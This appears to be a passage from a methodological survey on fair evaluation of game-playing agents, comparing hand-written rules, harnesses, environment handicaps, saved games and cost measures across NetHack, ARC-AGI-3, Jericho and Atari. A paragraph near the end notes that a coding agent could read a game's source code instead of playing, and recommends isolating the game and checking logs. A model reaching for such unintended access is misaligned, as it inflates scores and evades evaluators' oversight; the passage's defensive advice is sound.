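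Each rule gives the agent something it would otherwise have to learn. A reinforcement-learning agent would have to discover from its own games that prayer cures hunger, and that praying again too soon doesn't work. AutoAscend's programmers only had to know this or look it up. The program plays a different dungeon every game, so it can't be replaying stored moves. But in Chollet's terms, the dungeons are new only to the system, not to its developers.

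### "Almost 3" and "over four times"

Published figures for the gap between symbolic and neural agents differ. The NetHack Challenge's report says that the top symbolic agent, AutoAscend, beat the top neural agent, RAPH, which won the neural track, "by a factor of almost 3" in median score. Piterbarg and colleagues write that symbolic agents won by a factor of more than four. They don't name the agents they compared, but their introduction refers to "purely neural" approaches. RAPH was not purely neural, so they may have used a different neural agent.

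| Agent | What people wrote | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | Everything | Nothing |
| RAPH | Rules for eating, exploring and handling items, and the map reader that feeds the network | The choice of action when a monster is near |
| Kakao Brain | The menu of actions, the encoding of items, extra rewards for five roles | Every choice of action |

RAPH's median is roughly 1,800 if the gap is threefold, and the other agent's is below about 1,325 if the gap is more than fourfold. Both gaps can be right, because the size of the gap depends on how much hand-written code an agent may contain and still count as neural. Piterbarg and colleagues treat the third-placed neural entry as the best fully data-driven one, since human help went even into the network from Kakao Brain, whose designers rewarded Healers for regaining health and Wizards for killing with spells.

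The organisers also report that both winning symbolic teams had intended to enter the neural track, but switched because their symbolic methods "scaled much better". This is only an anecdote, but it partly answers the objection that the symbolic teams may simply have had better programmers, because the same people had considered both approaches and made faster progress with rules.

### Training networks on AutoAscend's games

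If AutoAscend's advantage is knowledge, a network might be able to learn it from the program's games. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded about 110,000 of these games, containing some 3.2 billion moves, and labelled each move with the strategy that produced it. They then trained networks to imitate the moves, each for 48 hours on one GPU.

| Agent | Median score |
|---|---|
| Network that copies moves | 403 |
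| Same network, also trained on the strategy labels | 614 |
| Larger network with a transformer, moves only | 914 |
| Smaller network with strategy labels and reinforcement learning | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 4,918 |

The strategy labels raised the smaller network's score by about half, which suggests that part of what it lacked was AutoAscend's division of the game into separate jobs. But even the best imitator reached only a fifth of AutoAscend's score. Training on more games seemed unlikely to help much, because the imitators' average score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of games approached 100,000, while AutoAscend averaged about 8,500. A network with twice as many parameters did worse.

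Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that more data and bigger networks alone won't close the gap. This is convincing for networks trained on this budget, but less so for imitation in general, because the recordings contain only the text and colours on the screen, which carry less information than the structured data the game's interface also provides. Some of AutoAscend's decisions may have depended on information that the imitators never had.

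Most tables would list these networks as neural agents, although all of them learned from hand-written rules. The leader on Agentick has the same problem because it copied moves from Berseth's reference programs. A table should list the program that an agent imitated, since the family label doesn't show it.

### Language models on NetHack

Language models did very badly on NetHack at first. In the 2024 results listed in BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress towards winning. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results. Its harness, also called PRO-LONG, writes every observation and action to a log, which the model searches with code. ARC Prize also tried this harness with GPT-6 Astra.

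| Agent | Progress | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.57% | Average of 5 games |
| GPT-5.2 in Glyphbox | 12.56% | Best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra in BALROG's own harness | 20.61% | Best of 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 in PRO-LONG, first game | 25.66% | Best of 10 games |
| GPT-5.6 in PRO-LONG, up to five games in a row | 24.5% | Best game in each series, averaged over 10 series |
| GPT-5.6 in PRO-LONG, up to five games in a row | 40.8% | Best game in any of the 10 series |

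Models have clearly improved a lot, but the table exaggerates the improvement because only the first row is an ordinary average. The 40.8% also came from replaying one fixed random seed, which gave the agent the same dungeon every game. It kept its log between games and could use what it had recorded about that dungeon, while AutoAscend played a new dungeon each time.

The log raised the model's average for its best game in a series from 13.5% to 24.5%. But the first-game figures are the right measure of how well an agent plays a dungeon it has never entered, and Fox and colleagues report that all the agents were still weak on their first game.

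These agents can have hand-written rules too. Glyphbox, for example, gives the model ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring levels automatically, so its programmer has done part of the job that AutoAscend's exploration strategy does. PRO-LONG scored higher without such commands, but it used a newer model, so we can't tell from the two results whether the commands helped.

### Game score and progression

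AutoAscend's 5,300 and Astra's 20.61% are results on different measures, so comparing them can't show whether language models have overtaken hand-written rules.

The challenge used NetHack's own score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and much else. BALROG's designers thought this a poor guide to how far a player had got, so they used records of human games to build another measure:

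progress = the higher of P(win | dungeon level reached) and P(win | experience level reached)

Here P(win | …) is the share of human players who went on to win after reaching that level. The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

Points can't be converted into the percentage measure at a fixed rate. According to Hambro and colleagues, a winning game needs at least 12,200 points. One in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000 without coming close to winning. Many contest entries stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed easy monsters, which raises the score but can't win the game. An agent that runs down every staircase and dies on level 10 would score few points but get a respectable percentage.

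That percentage is also based on human players, who have usually prepared for level 10 by the time they reach it. It is a poor guide to the chances of an agent that arrived with its starting equipment, so Astra's best game doesn't mean that Astra would win one game in five.

The test conditions also differ. Fox and colleagues stop each game after 20,000 actions, but AutoAscend's median game in Piterbarg and colleagues' recordings lasted about 27,500. If both papers count actions in roughly the same way, the 20,000-action limit would have cut short more than half of AutoAscend's games.

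We therefore can't tell from these figures which agent plays better. AutoAscend's code is public, so an evaluator could run it under BALROG's rules to find out. Alternatively, evaluators could record both measures for every agent, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) does in its NetHack experiments.

### A harness with a strategy in it

The ARC Prize Foundation tested how much a harness built for a particular benchmark can add. It hired researchers to write general harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and showed them three of the 25 public games. It then ran the harnesses on all 25, including the 22 games the researchers had not seen.

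In this test, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. The model was the same throughout, so the entire gain on TR87 came from the harness.

The foundation concludes that the way the games are presented to the model doesn't limit its performance, because with the right strategy it can play through the same interface. The TR87 result supports this well, at least for that game. The foundation also concludes that tuned harnesses that perform well on games their builders had seen don't do so on unseen ones. The two examples don't show that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had seen. The harness carried over almost perfectly to one unseen game and not at all to the other.

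To show overfitting, the foundation would have to compare the average gain on the three seen games with the average gain on the other 22. The two games do show how much a harness's help can vary. An average of 49% would describe neither game, so results for tuned harnesses should include scores for each game.

The foundation's contest, which uses hidden games, provides better evidence for its worry. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that one winning entry had its best run with all the extra machinery its author had built turned off. The author had also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

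### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Several systems now score close to 100% on the public games, but they differ greatly in how much of the problem-solving humans did. At the extreme, the foundation's program replays recorded human play.

Schema, a harness for Claude models, replaces the standard coding tools with twelve of its own. The model writes a function that predicts the game's next screen, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves. The harness contains no solutions to the games, so the human contribution is the choice of this method. Tycho takes a similar approach but lets the agent decide whether to build a model of the game.

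| System | Score | Which attempts count | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay program | 100% | Stored human play | Not given |
| Schema | 99.0% | Better of up to two attempts at each game | $6,447, kept attempts only |
| Tycho | 100.0% | Leaderboard entry gives no rule | $2,986 |
| PRO-LONG with Claude Fable 5 | 94.6% | Single attempts | $1,500 |
| PRO-LONG with Claude Fable 5 | 97.4% | Better of two, though some games had only one | $1,750 |

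Fox and colleagues point out that Schema's reported cost covers only the attempts it kept, so the full cost was higher. Tycho's $2,986 is self-reported on ARC Prize's community leaderboard. *Tycho* (2026), the paper about the system, estimates $4,880 in one comparison and $6,510 in another, at list prices. These figures may reflect different runs or different pricing methods, so the cost of the 100% score is unclear.

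Keeping only the best of several attempts can raise a score more than anything in the harness does. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% on single attempts. When Fox and colleagues took the same agent's best of five attempts at each game, the average rose by about 19 points to 60.1%.

All these systems ran on games that their builders could study beforehand, so the scores don't show how well the harnesses would do on hidden games. Harness tuning may not matter much longer for ARC-AGI-3, because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the semi-private games using ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which contains no strategies for the puzzles.

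### Measuring human effort

Working hours are the most direct measure of human effort, but the NetHack reports don't give them. The contest ran for 144 days, but a team might have worked on its entry every evening or for only one week. Builders have to log hours as they work, because estimates made afterwards are unreliable. It helps to separate the time spent studying the task, writing rules, and adjusting them after seeing scores. The adjustment time deserves the most suspicion, because that is when rules start to fit the test.

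Even a careful log of hours leaves out borrowed work. NVIDIA says it took design principles for its ARC-AGI-3 system from an earlier harness, VISTA, and wrote its own version of the interface. NVIDIA's hours would not include the time VISTA's builders spent finding out what worked. Builders should name the earlier systems they drew on, including their own. *PRO-LONG*, for example, has the same four authors as an agent that was already on the community leaderboard in March 2026. That agent also searched game logs with code.

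Lines of task-specific code are easier to count after the fact, and the count should include prompts. But it is a rough measure, as a comparison of three agents by Fox and colleagues shows. All three used GPT-5.5 on the public games with the same limit on actions.

| Agent | Prompt written by people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent without a log | Basic instructions | 24.0% |
| PRO-LONG | About 30 lines | 41.2% |
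| baseline1 | About 600 lines, plus helper scripts and two subagents | 45.1% |

The log added 17 points with hardly any text. The much longer prompt and extra machinery in baseline1 came with four more points, which is close to the margin of error on PRO-LONG's score. A single line, such as AutoAscend's rule about waiting 500 turns between prayers, can also contain a lot of expertise. It is most useful to count the lines somebody would have to rewrite before the agent could play a different game, and to describe briefly what those lines do.

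Removing a rule and rerunning the agent gives a better idea of how much the rule contributes. The first two rows above amount to such a test. For AutoAscend, an evaluator could switch off the food rules and see how far the median falls.

Evaluators also need to know which tasks the builders had seen. The foundation's test is a good example because it gave the researchers three named games and withheld the rest. Evaluators should report scores on seen and unseen games separately. If a program searched for the harness, the games it used in the search also count as seen.

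The most revealing test changes the game's rules after the builders have finished. If an evaluator changed which corpses are poisonous in NetHack, AutoAscend would keep using its old list until somebody edited it. The score right after the change shows how much the program's performance depended on rules written for the original game. The evaluator can then let the builders repair the program and record how long it takes, which is the adaptation cost that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted researchers to report. As in *Mars*, the test also needs an agent with no preparation for either version, to check whether the new game is harder.

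### The program or the programmer

AutoAscend's win was legitimate under the challenge's rules. The organisers asked for the best NetHack player anyone could build by any means, and hand-written rules worked best. The studio that wanted a solver for one dungeon game would judge AutoAscend the same way.

A ban on human knowledge would also be hard to apply consistently. The neural teams used such knowledge to design rewards and menus of actions. A language model has very likely read the same NetHack wiki that AutoAscend's programmers consulted, and it seems odd to allow that knowledge when a model learns it in pretraining but not when a programmer writes it into rules.

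The case against counting scores that depend on hand-written rules or tuned harnesses is that such scores partly reflect the work of the people who wrote them. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps tuned harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason, which is right for a test of adaptation. AutoAscend's score of 5,300 is no evidence that the program could play any other game, and it almost certainly couldn't.

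The blogger momom2 argues in *momom2's shortform* that refusing to allow harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 is like refusing to allow step-by-step reasoning on the first ARC puzzles. Step-by-step reasoning helps with tax law as well as with puzzles, so the comparison is fair for something like PRO-LONG's log, which also helped on NetHack. It is not fair for a strategy that somebody wrote after playing the test games, because that strategy may help only on those games.

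momom2 also predicted that the benchmark would become easy once models learned to build harnesses for themselves. Something like this has happened. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code, it produced its own maze solver, much as AutoAscend's programmers had written routines for finding paths. If a model writes such a routine during the test, that is test-time learning. If a person writes it beforehand, it is a hand-crafted heuristic, even if the two pieces of code are identical. An evaluator therefore has to record who wrote each rule and when.

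A symbolic program and its programmers adapt to a new game together. An evaluator can test them fairly by giving every team, neural or symbolic, a game that nobody has seen and the same limits on working hours and computing. The NetHack Challenge came close to this, but it used a famous old game and didn't limit working hours or computing.

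## Stating what access each agent has to the environment

The NetHack Challenge did give every agent the same software interface, but many comparisons don't. One agent may get the screen as an image, another a list of the objects on it, and another permission to save the game before every risky move. These are evaluation privileges too, and they can matter more than the agents' designs because they change how hard the task is.

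### Six kinds of access

| Access | Agents that tend to have it | How it raises scores |
|---|---|---|
| Structured state, such as a list of objects instead of an image | Symbolic programs, language models | The agent doesn't have to work out what is on the screen |
| A list of valid actions | Language models, reinforcement-learning agents in text games | The agent wastes no moves on commands that do nothing |
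| Saving and restoring the game | Search programs, some reinforcement-learning agents in training | The agent can practise a hard spot without repeating the route to it |
| A copy of the simulator | Symbolic programs that search | The agent can test a plan before committing to it |
| A fixed random seed | Any agent with repeated attempts, above all one that stores routes | Whatever worked once will work again |
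| The game's source code | Symbolic programs, through their programmers, and language models with coding tools | The rules are there to read, including ones that play would rarely reveal |

The middle column is only a rough guide, so it's worth checking each agent. In the Crafter comparison, for example, GPT-4 received a text list of nearby objects, while DreamerV3 received the image.

It also matters whether somebody gave the agent an aid or the agent made it, which a table entry that says only "plans with a simulator" doesn't show. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on the standard software for testing agents on Atari games. Almost all the successful planning programs used the game emulator itself as their model of the game, so their predictions were always right. Models that agents had learned from play were usually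 accurate for only a short time before errors built up. An agent that writes its own simulation of an ARC-AGI-3 game may also get it wrong, and has to check it by taking actions that the benchmark counts.

### Jericho's handicaps

Jericho is software that lets agents play text adventures such as *Zork*. The player reads a description, types a command such as "open mailbox", and reads what happens. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, introduced Jericho and listed five optional aids, which they called handicaps:

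1. A fixed random seed, which makes the game deterministic.
2. Saving and loading the game.
3. The game's own vocabulary and command templates, such as "put _ in _".
4. The world object tree, an internal record of where the player and all the objects are.
5. Detection of changes in the game world, which identifies valid actions.

They reported which handicaps each of their agents used and encouraged later papers to do the same.

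The last one greatly reduces the search. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that the game might understand 100 million of these and that only a hundred might change anything at a given moment. Templates alone reduce the choice to about 98 million commands in a typical game.

To find the valid actions, Jericho saves the game, tries a candidate command, checks whether the object tree has changed, and restores the game. It repeats this for every template and every combination of nearby objects. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) notes that these checks make the environment much slower. The list also gives the agent information about the result of its next move. If "unlock chest with key" is on the list, the agent knows that the key fits before trying it.

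Hausknecht and colleagues tested three agents and a random baseline on 32 games. DRRN and TDQN are reinforcement-learning agents trained separately on each game. NAIL follows hand-written rules for mapping and for judging which commands work, and uses a language model to decide how to interact with objects.

| Agent | Valid actions | Saving and loading | Practice per game | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
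| Random commands | No | No | None | 1.8% |
| NAIL | No | No | None | 4.9% |
| TDQN | Used as a training signal | Yes | 1 million steps | 6.1% |
| DRRN | Chooses from the list | Yes | 1.6 million steps | 10.7% |

At each step, both learning agents also saved the game, typed "look" and "inventory" to get extra observations, and then restored the game so that these commands didn't use up a turn. Only valid actions counted towards their limit of 100 steps per attempt.

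DRRN's lead over TDQN is easier to interpret than its lead over NAIL, because DRRN and TDQN had the same handicaps. DRRN probably beat TDQN because choosing from a short list is easier than building a command, although it also had more practice. Its lead over NAIL could come from differences in handicaps, practice or learning method.

Hausknecht and colleagues say they don't intend the scores as a ranking, because the agents had different training, assumptions and handicaps. But they also take the learning agents' lead over NAIL as a sign that learning from data is promising compared with writing rules by hand. Supporting that conclusion would require giving NAIL the same handicaps as DRRN, or running DRRN without them.

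Researchers still use these games. In Lou and colleagues' experiments, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 39.8 points on *Zork 1* without learning between attempts, compared with 32.6 for DRRN in 2019. Readers can learn very little about the agents from these scores without knowing the handicaps and step limits used for each.

### Random repeats in Atari games

Atari games have an older version of this problem. In almost all of them, the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses.

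Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random variation. In an earlier study, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

*Sticky actions* are a remedy for agents that replay memorised sequences. At each step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. If each action in a memorised sequence differs from the one before, the chance that 20 in a row go through as planned is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Unlike an agent that watches the screen, one that plays from memory can't correct for a late move.

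On the game Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same.

Researchers had already tried other kinds of randomness, most commonly making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. This changes only the starting point, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones is harsher, because a single wrong move can make a careful player fall off a ledge.

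Sticky actions were part of a wider attempt to get everyone to test under the same conditions. Machado and colleagues also recommended that researchers

- end an attempt when the game is over, without using the number of lives left as an extra signal;
- choose an agent's settings on one group of games and test it on others;
- measure training in frames, including skipped ones, because better players have longer attempts and so get more data from the same number of attempts;
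- report the average of the last 100 training attempts at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

This advice made results much easier to compare. But sticky actions don't stop an agent from loading a saved game, which was the larger advantage on one of the hardest Atari games.

### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and collect keys, with long stretches between rewards. Most reinforcement-learning agents never got out of the first room.

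Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, takes random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. If it finds a better route to an old situation, it replaces the stored route. To avoid storing millions of nearly identical screens, it shrinks each one to a tiny grey image and treats screens whose shrunken images match as the same situation.

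Being able to return to a saved point can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose there are ten obstacles before the first reward, and random play has a one in ten chance of passing each. An agent that goes back to the start after every failure needs ten billion attempts on average to pass all ten, while an agent that saves after each obstacle needs about ten tries at each, or a hundred in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning could do better than random play once it had some rewards to learn from, but here it has none until it passes all ten obstacles.

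The first version of Go-Explore loaded saved games to return to places it had already reached. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that this let it finish the first level 45 times faster than replaying the stored moves did. A second phase trained a neural network to imitate the best routes, so that the final agent could cope with some randomness. This phase also loaded saved games, starting the network near the end of a route and moving the starting point back as the network improved. OpenAI had developed this method, and acknowledged in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* that rival imitation methods needed less control over the environment.

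Some versions of Go-Explore also had domain knowledge. Hand-written code read the character's position, room, level and keys from the screen, and these versions grouped situations by those features instead of comparing shrunken screens. The final network still played from the image alone. The later results in this table come from *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020).

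| Version | Loads saved games in training | Domain knowledge | Randomness in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Yes | No | Random wait at the start | 35,410 |
| November 2018 | Yes | Yes | Random wait at the start | 469,209 |
| December 2018 | Yes | No | Sticky actions | 33,836 |
| December 2018 | Yes | Yes | Sticky actions | 281,264 |
| 2020 | Yes | No | Sticky actions | 43,791 |
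| 2020 | Yes | Yes | Sticky actions | 1,731,645 |
| 2020, policy-based | No | Yes | Sticky actions | 97,728 |

In the 2020 results, domain knowledge multiplied the score by about 40. Lehman and colleagues' announcement led with scores of over two million, which were the best results of the version with domain knowledge, not its average. Without domain knowledge, the average was still three times the previous record of 11,347.

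#### The dispute over deterministic play

The announcement drew criticism within days. The Register (2018) reported the objection that the method worked because the game was deterministic. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, added that the previous record came from a test with sticky actions, while Go-Explore's test had only the random wait. Irpan thought this was easy to fix, and within three weeks Lehman and colleagues had published the December scores.

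Irpan cared more about the training. Loading saved games and replaying moves both require an environment that most real problems don't offer, and the earlier record holder hadn't used either. Irpan also doubted that a solution found without randomness could always be made robust afterwards. In Irpan's example, an archer can aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. With no wind, the tiny target is the better choice. If the wind then picks up, an agent in imitation training is stuck trying to hit a target that nobody could hit reliably.

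Lehman and colleagues replied that a rescue robot has to cope with randomness when it looks for survivors, but it is fine for it to train in a simulator without any. They proposed separate benchmarks, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in both training and testing. They accepted that Go-Explore had no result on the second benchmark, where an earlier method had the best result.

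Access to a simulator is a legitimate advantage when the final user will have one too. But Irpan is right about the comparison, because a record set by restoring saved games doesn't show that Go-Explore explores better than a method that had to play its way back every time. Machado and colleagues had also proposed sticky actions for training as well as testing. Go-Explore added them only in its later stages, which met part of that standard.

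#### Go-Explore without saved games

Ecoffet and colleagues answered the criticism with *policy-based Go-Explore*, which trains a network to return to a chosen situation by following the best known route to it, one stage at a time. The network has to handle randomness from the start of training, and it can also replace some of the random actions used to explore.

The policy-based version averaged 97,728, about eight times the best earlier score that Ecoffet and colleagues counted, so Go-Explore doesn't need saved games to do very well. But they tested this version only with domain knowledge. The version that loaded saved games scored 43,791 without domain knowledge and 1,731,645 with it, and the second score is the fair comparison. It is about 18 times the policy-based agent's score. More training might have closed some of that gap, since the policy-based agent was still improving when its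 run ended.

The experiment leaves out a version with neither saved games nor domain knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the eightfold lead came from the exploration method and how much from the hand-written description of the game.

Ecoffet and colleagues came closer to a fair test in a simulated task where a robot arm puts an object on a shelf. They gave a rival exploration method the same structured information about the gripper and the object that Go-Explore had. The rival found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. Structured information alone therefore doesn't explain Go-Explore's success on this task, though the test doesn't show how much saved games contributed compared with the rest of the method.

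A comparison should record agents' access in training and in the test separately. Every agent in the Go-Explore table plays the final test without loading a saved game, so a description of the test alone would have left out the main point of the dispute.

### Access in current benchmarks

Recent benchmarks usually write access into the rules, but they don't all choose the same rules.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a set of 25 text adventures for language models, saves the game automatically at every step and lets every agent restore any earlier point. The feature is included because human players also save often, and models played notably better with it. An agent's score is the furthest progress it makes at any point, so going back never lowers the score.

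They also publish separate scores with and without the games' official hint booklets. GPT-5 made 37.8% progress without hints and 70.0% with them. The hints helped some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini scored about the same without hints (23.2% and 22.4%), but with hints Gemini scored 60.6% and Grok 32.2%. An evaluator therefore can't correct for extra information by subtracting a fixed number of points, and has to run the agents under both conditions.

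*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can restart a level after losing, but the reset counts as an action. The agent can't restart the whole game for a better run or return to a finished level. Some games have an undo button, which restores the state from one move earlier.

Letting agents restore earlier states of the environment without penalty suits a test of whether an agent can eventually solve a puzzle. Counting each restore against them is better when the result should apply to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

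Agents in ARC-AGI-3 get a list of available actions, and its length depends on the game. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a game with only arrow keys offers four choices per move, while a game with clicking offers 4,096, one for each cell. A harness that suggests clicks only on visible objects would remove most of those choices, much as Jericho's list does. The official harness requires the model to name an available action and prompts it again if a structured answer is invalid, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*.

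A uniform interface doesn't guarantee that every model receives the same observation, because a harness can process the grid first. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a harness that turns the grid into statements such as "obj 2 (purple rectangle): reachable in 5 steps". The model then receives structured state with some of the route-finding already done, even though the game supplied only a grid. Processing can also hurt performance. During development, one version of the harness sent only the changes between frames instead of the full frame, and models missed effects far from where they had acted, concluded that working controls did nothing, and got stuck in loops.

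*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) prints the exact description and messages that its agents receive. The agents get each frame both as exact text and as an image. They are also told that later levels often build on earlier ones, a small hint that readers can take into account only because the paper includes it. ARC Prize likewise specifies any defined set of actions or tools in public configuration files, and gives human players the same actions as buttons and keys.

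Evaluators need to control access to source code more carefully now that many agents can open files and run programs. ARC Prize publishes its public games as open source, so a coding agent with internet access, or with the game installed on its own machine, could read the rules instead of discovering them. Evaluators should run the game on a separate machine that exposes only observations and actions, and check the agent's logs for attempts to access anything else.

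## Measuring inference cost and total cost

An agent with a copy of the game can rehearse a plan thousands of times before it makes a move, but ARC-AGI-3 scores don't include the cost of that computing. An agent's *inference cost* is what it takes to run the agent on a test. Evaluators measure it in money, tokens, computing operations or time, and the choice of unit can change the ranking. None of these measures includes what people spent before the test began, unless the evaluator adds it.

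### Units of cost

| Unit | What it captures | How it misleads across families |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars at list price | What a customer would pay | Prices include the seller's profit or loss, and they change |
| Tokens | How much text a model reads and writes | Frozen networks and symbolic programs use none |
| Computing operations | The arithmetic, whatever it costs | Companies rarely publish enough to count it, and symbolic programs do little arithmetic |
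| Wall-clock time | How long the user waits | It depends on the machine and on how many runs share it |
| Hardware limit | The most that any entrant could use | Agents may use very different shares of it |

All four agent families can be compared in dollars, because API calls, rented graphics processors (GPUs) and programmers' time all have prices. But price is a poor measure of the resources an agent uses. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that OpenAI's model o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. The same agent doing the same work would have appeared five times cheaper to run after the price cut.

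Token counts don't change when a provider changes its prices, so they work well for comparing one model in several harnesses. They work less well for comparing different models, because a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one. They also combine tokens with different prices, since providers often charge less for input that has already been processed and cached. The harness in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reused 98.4% of its input from a cache. Assuming cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, its total input would cost about 11% of what it would at the normal price.

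Arithmetic operations are the best unit for comparing neural agents when the numbers are available. A common estimate for a language model is two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 27 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens before a move therefore needs about 54 trillion operations, not counting the tokens it reads. A simple game-playing network that uses each of its 10 million parameters once per move needs about 20 million. Outsiders usually can't make this estimate for commercial models, because the makers keep the parameter counts secret. Counting arithmetic operations also understates the work done by symbolic programs, which spend most of their time on comparisons and memory lookups.

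Elapsed time matters to users waiting for an answer, but large evaluations can distort it. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and they warn that providers' rate limits may have made their timings unrepresentative.

Which costs an evaluator includes can matter even more than the unit. ARC Prize paid the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 $115 per 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy used by a tester's brain would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. The fee is about 19,000 times the energy cost. An agent's API bill is comparable to the fee, since both are prices paid for the work. Comparing the bill with the electricity cost would be unfair to the agent, because API prices also have to cover machines, staff and profit.

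### Frozen prices and retail prices

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is a set of more than 2,400 problems in scientific research, such as finding papers and reproducing experiments. Its software logs how much each agent used each model. Because model prices change, the software converts this usage into dollars with a saved copy of a public price list. When Bragg and colleagues update the copy, they recalculate every agent's cost, so even agents tested a year apart are compared at the same prices.

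The cost figure includes cache discounts because agents increasingly use caching to save money. It excludes discounts for accepting slower service or sending requests in batches. It is good for ranking agents but may differ from what a buyer would pay today. If evaluators publish the token counts for each model, with cached input listed separately, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

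ARC Prize measures cost using providers' published retail prices, and its testing policy excludes the providers' own costs and margins. The result is close to what a customer would pay, and outsiders can check it. But a company could improve its model's position by selling it at a loss. The policy also has no rule for recalculating old results when prices change, so a cost from March and a cost from November may not be comparable.

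Retail prices can't be used to measure the cost of a model that isn't on sale yet. ARC Prize tested o3 before its release and estimated that the strongest configuration cost about $3,000 per puzzle. A few months later it raised the estimate to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Reports should label provisional costs as provisional, because an error that large can invalidate any conclusion about value for money.

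The cost of a run has to be measured directly, because a model with a lower price per token can cost more to run. Bragg and colleagues tested several models in the ReAct harness. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost between 3 and 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but they often took more steps or got stuck in loops. The agents using the cheaper models cost twice as much to run and scored lower.

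### The Pareto frontier

An evaluator who knows each agent's score and cost can find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both.

Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks at $1 each, agent B solves 70% at $10 each, and agent C solves 50% at $6 each. A is cheaper than C but solves less, and B solves more but costs more, so C is on the frontier. Yet nobody should use it. A user can send each task to A or B at random, and if a share p goes to B, the averages are

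cost = 1 + 9p dollars

score = 40 + 30p per cent

Setting p to 5/9 gives a score of about 57% for $6, seven points higher than C at the same cost. Setting p to 1/3 matches C's score of 50% for $4.

On a graph, these mixtures lie on the straight line between A and B, and C falls below it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw their frontier along the outer edge of all such lines (the convex hull). They include the point where cost and score are both zero, because a user can always choose not to run an agent.

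Random mixing improves averages over many tasks, so it doesn't help someone with one important task. If the user can check answers cheaply and reliably, it is better to run A on every task and then run B on the ones A fails than to mix them randomly. That costs $1 + 0.6 × $10 = $7 per task if B costs no more to run on those tasks than on others. It solves at least the 70% that B would have solved alone, so it is also better than running B alone for $10.

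Near the top of a frontier, small gains in score can cost a lot. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, baseline1 has a reported score of 99.0% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $400. Retrodict, which makes a model check its guesses about the rules against a log of past frames before it acts, has a reported 99.9% for $654, or 0.9 points more for an extra $254. Tycho has a reported 100.0% for $2,986, or another 0.1 points for an extra $2,332. A difference of 0.1 points could easily be luck, so Tycho may be no better than Retrodict. Schema is well off the frontier, since it cost about 16 times as much as baseline1 for the same score.

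### Cost-controlled evaluation

The main reason to report cost beside accuracy is that spending more can raise accuracy without any improvement in method. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by several of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had produced needlessly complex and expensive agents, and proposed that designers optimise accuracy and cost together. Bragg and colleagues cite that research when they point out that even a majority vote over repeated runs can raise a score.

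Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. Taking the majority of five answers raises its accuracy to 68% but costs five times as much. If a researcher compares a new method that makes five calls with an old one that makes a single call, the new method could gain eight points from voting alone. A fair comparison would give the old agent the same budget.

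Prices fall quickly, so an agent that is expensive today may be affordable next year. That is a good reason to publish the accuracy of expensive agents, but papers should still report their cost, because readers need it to tell whether the method or the budget produced the gain.

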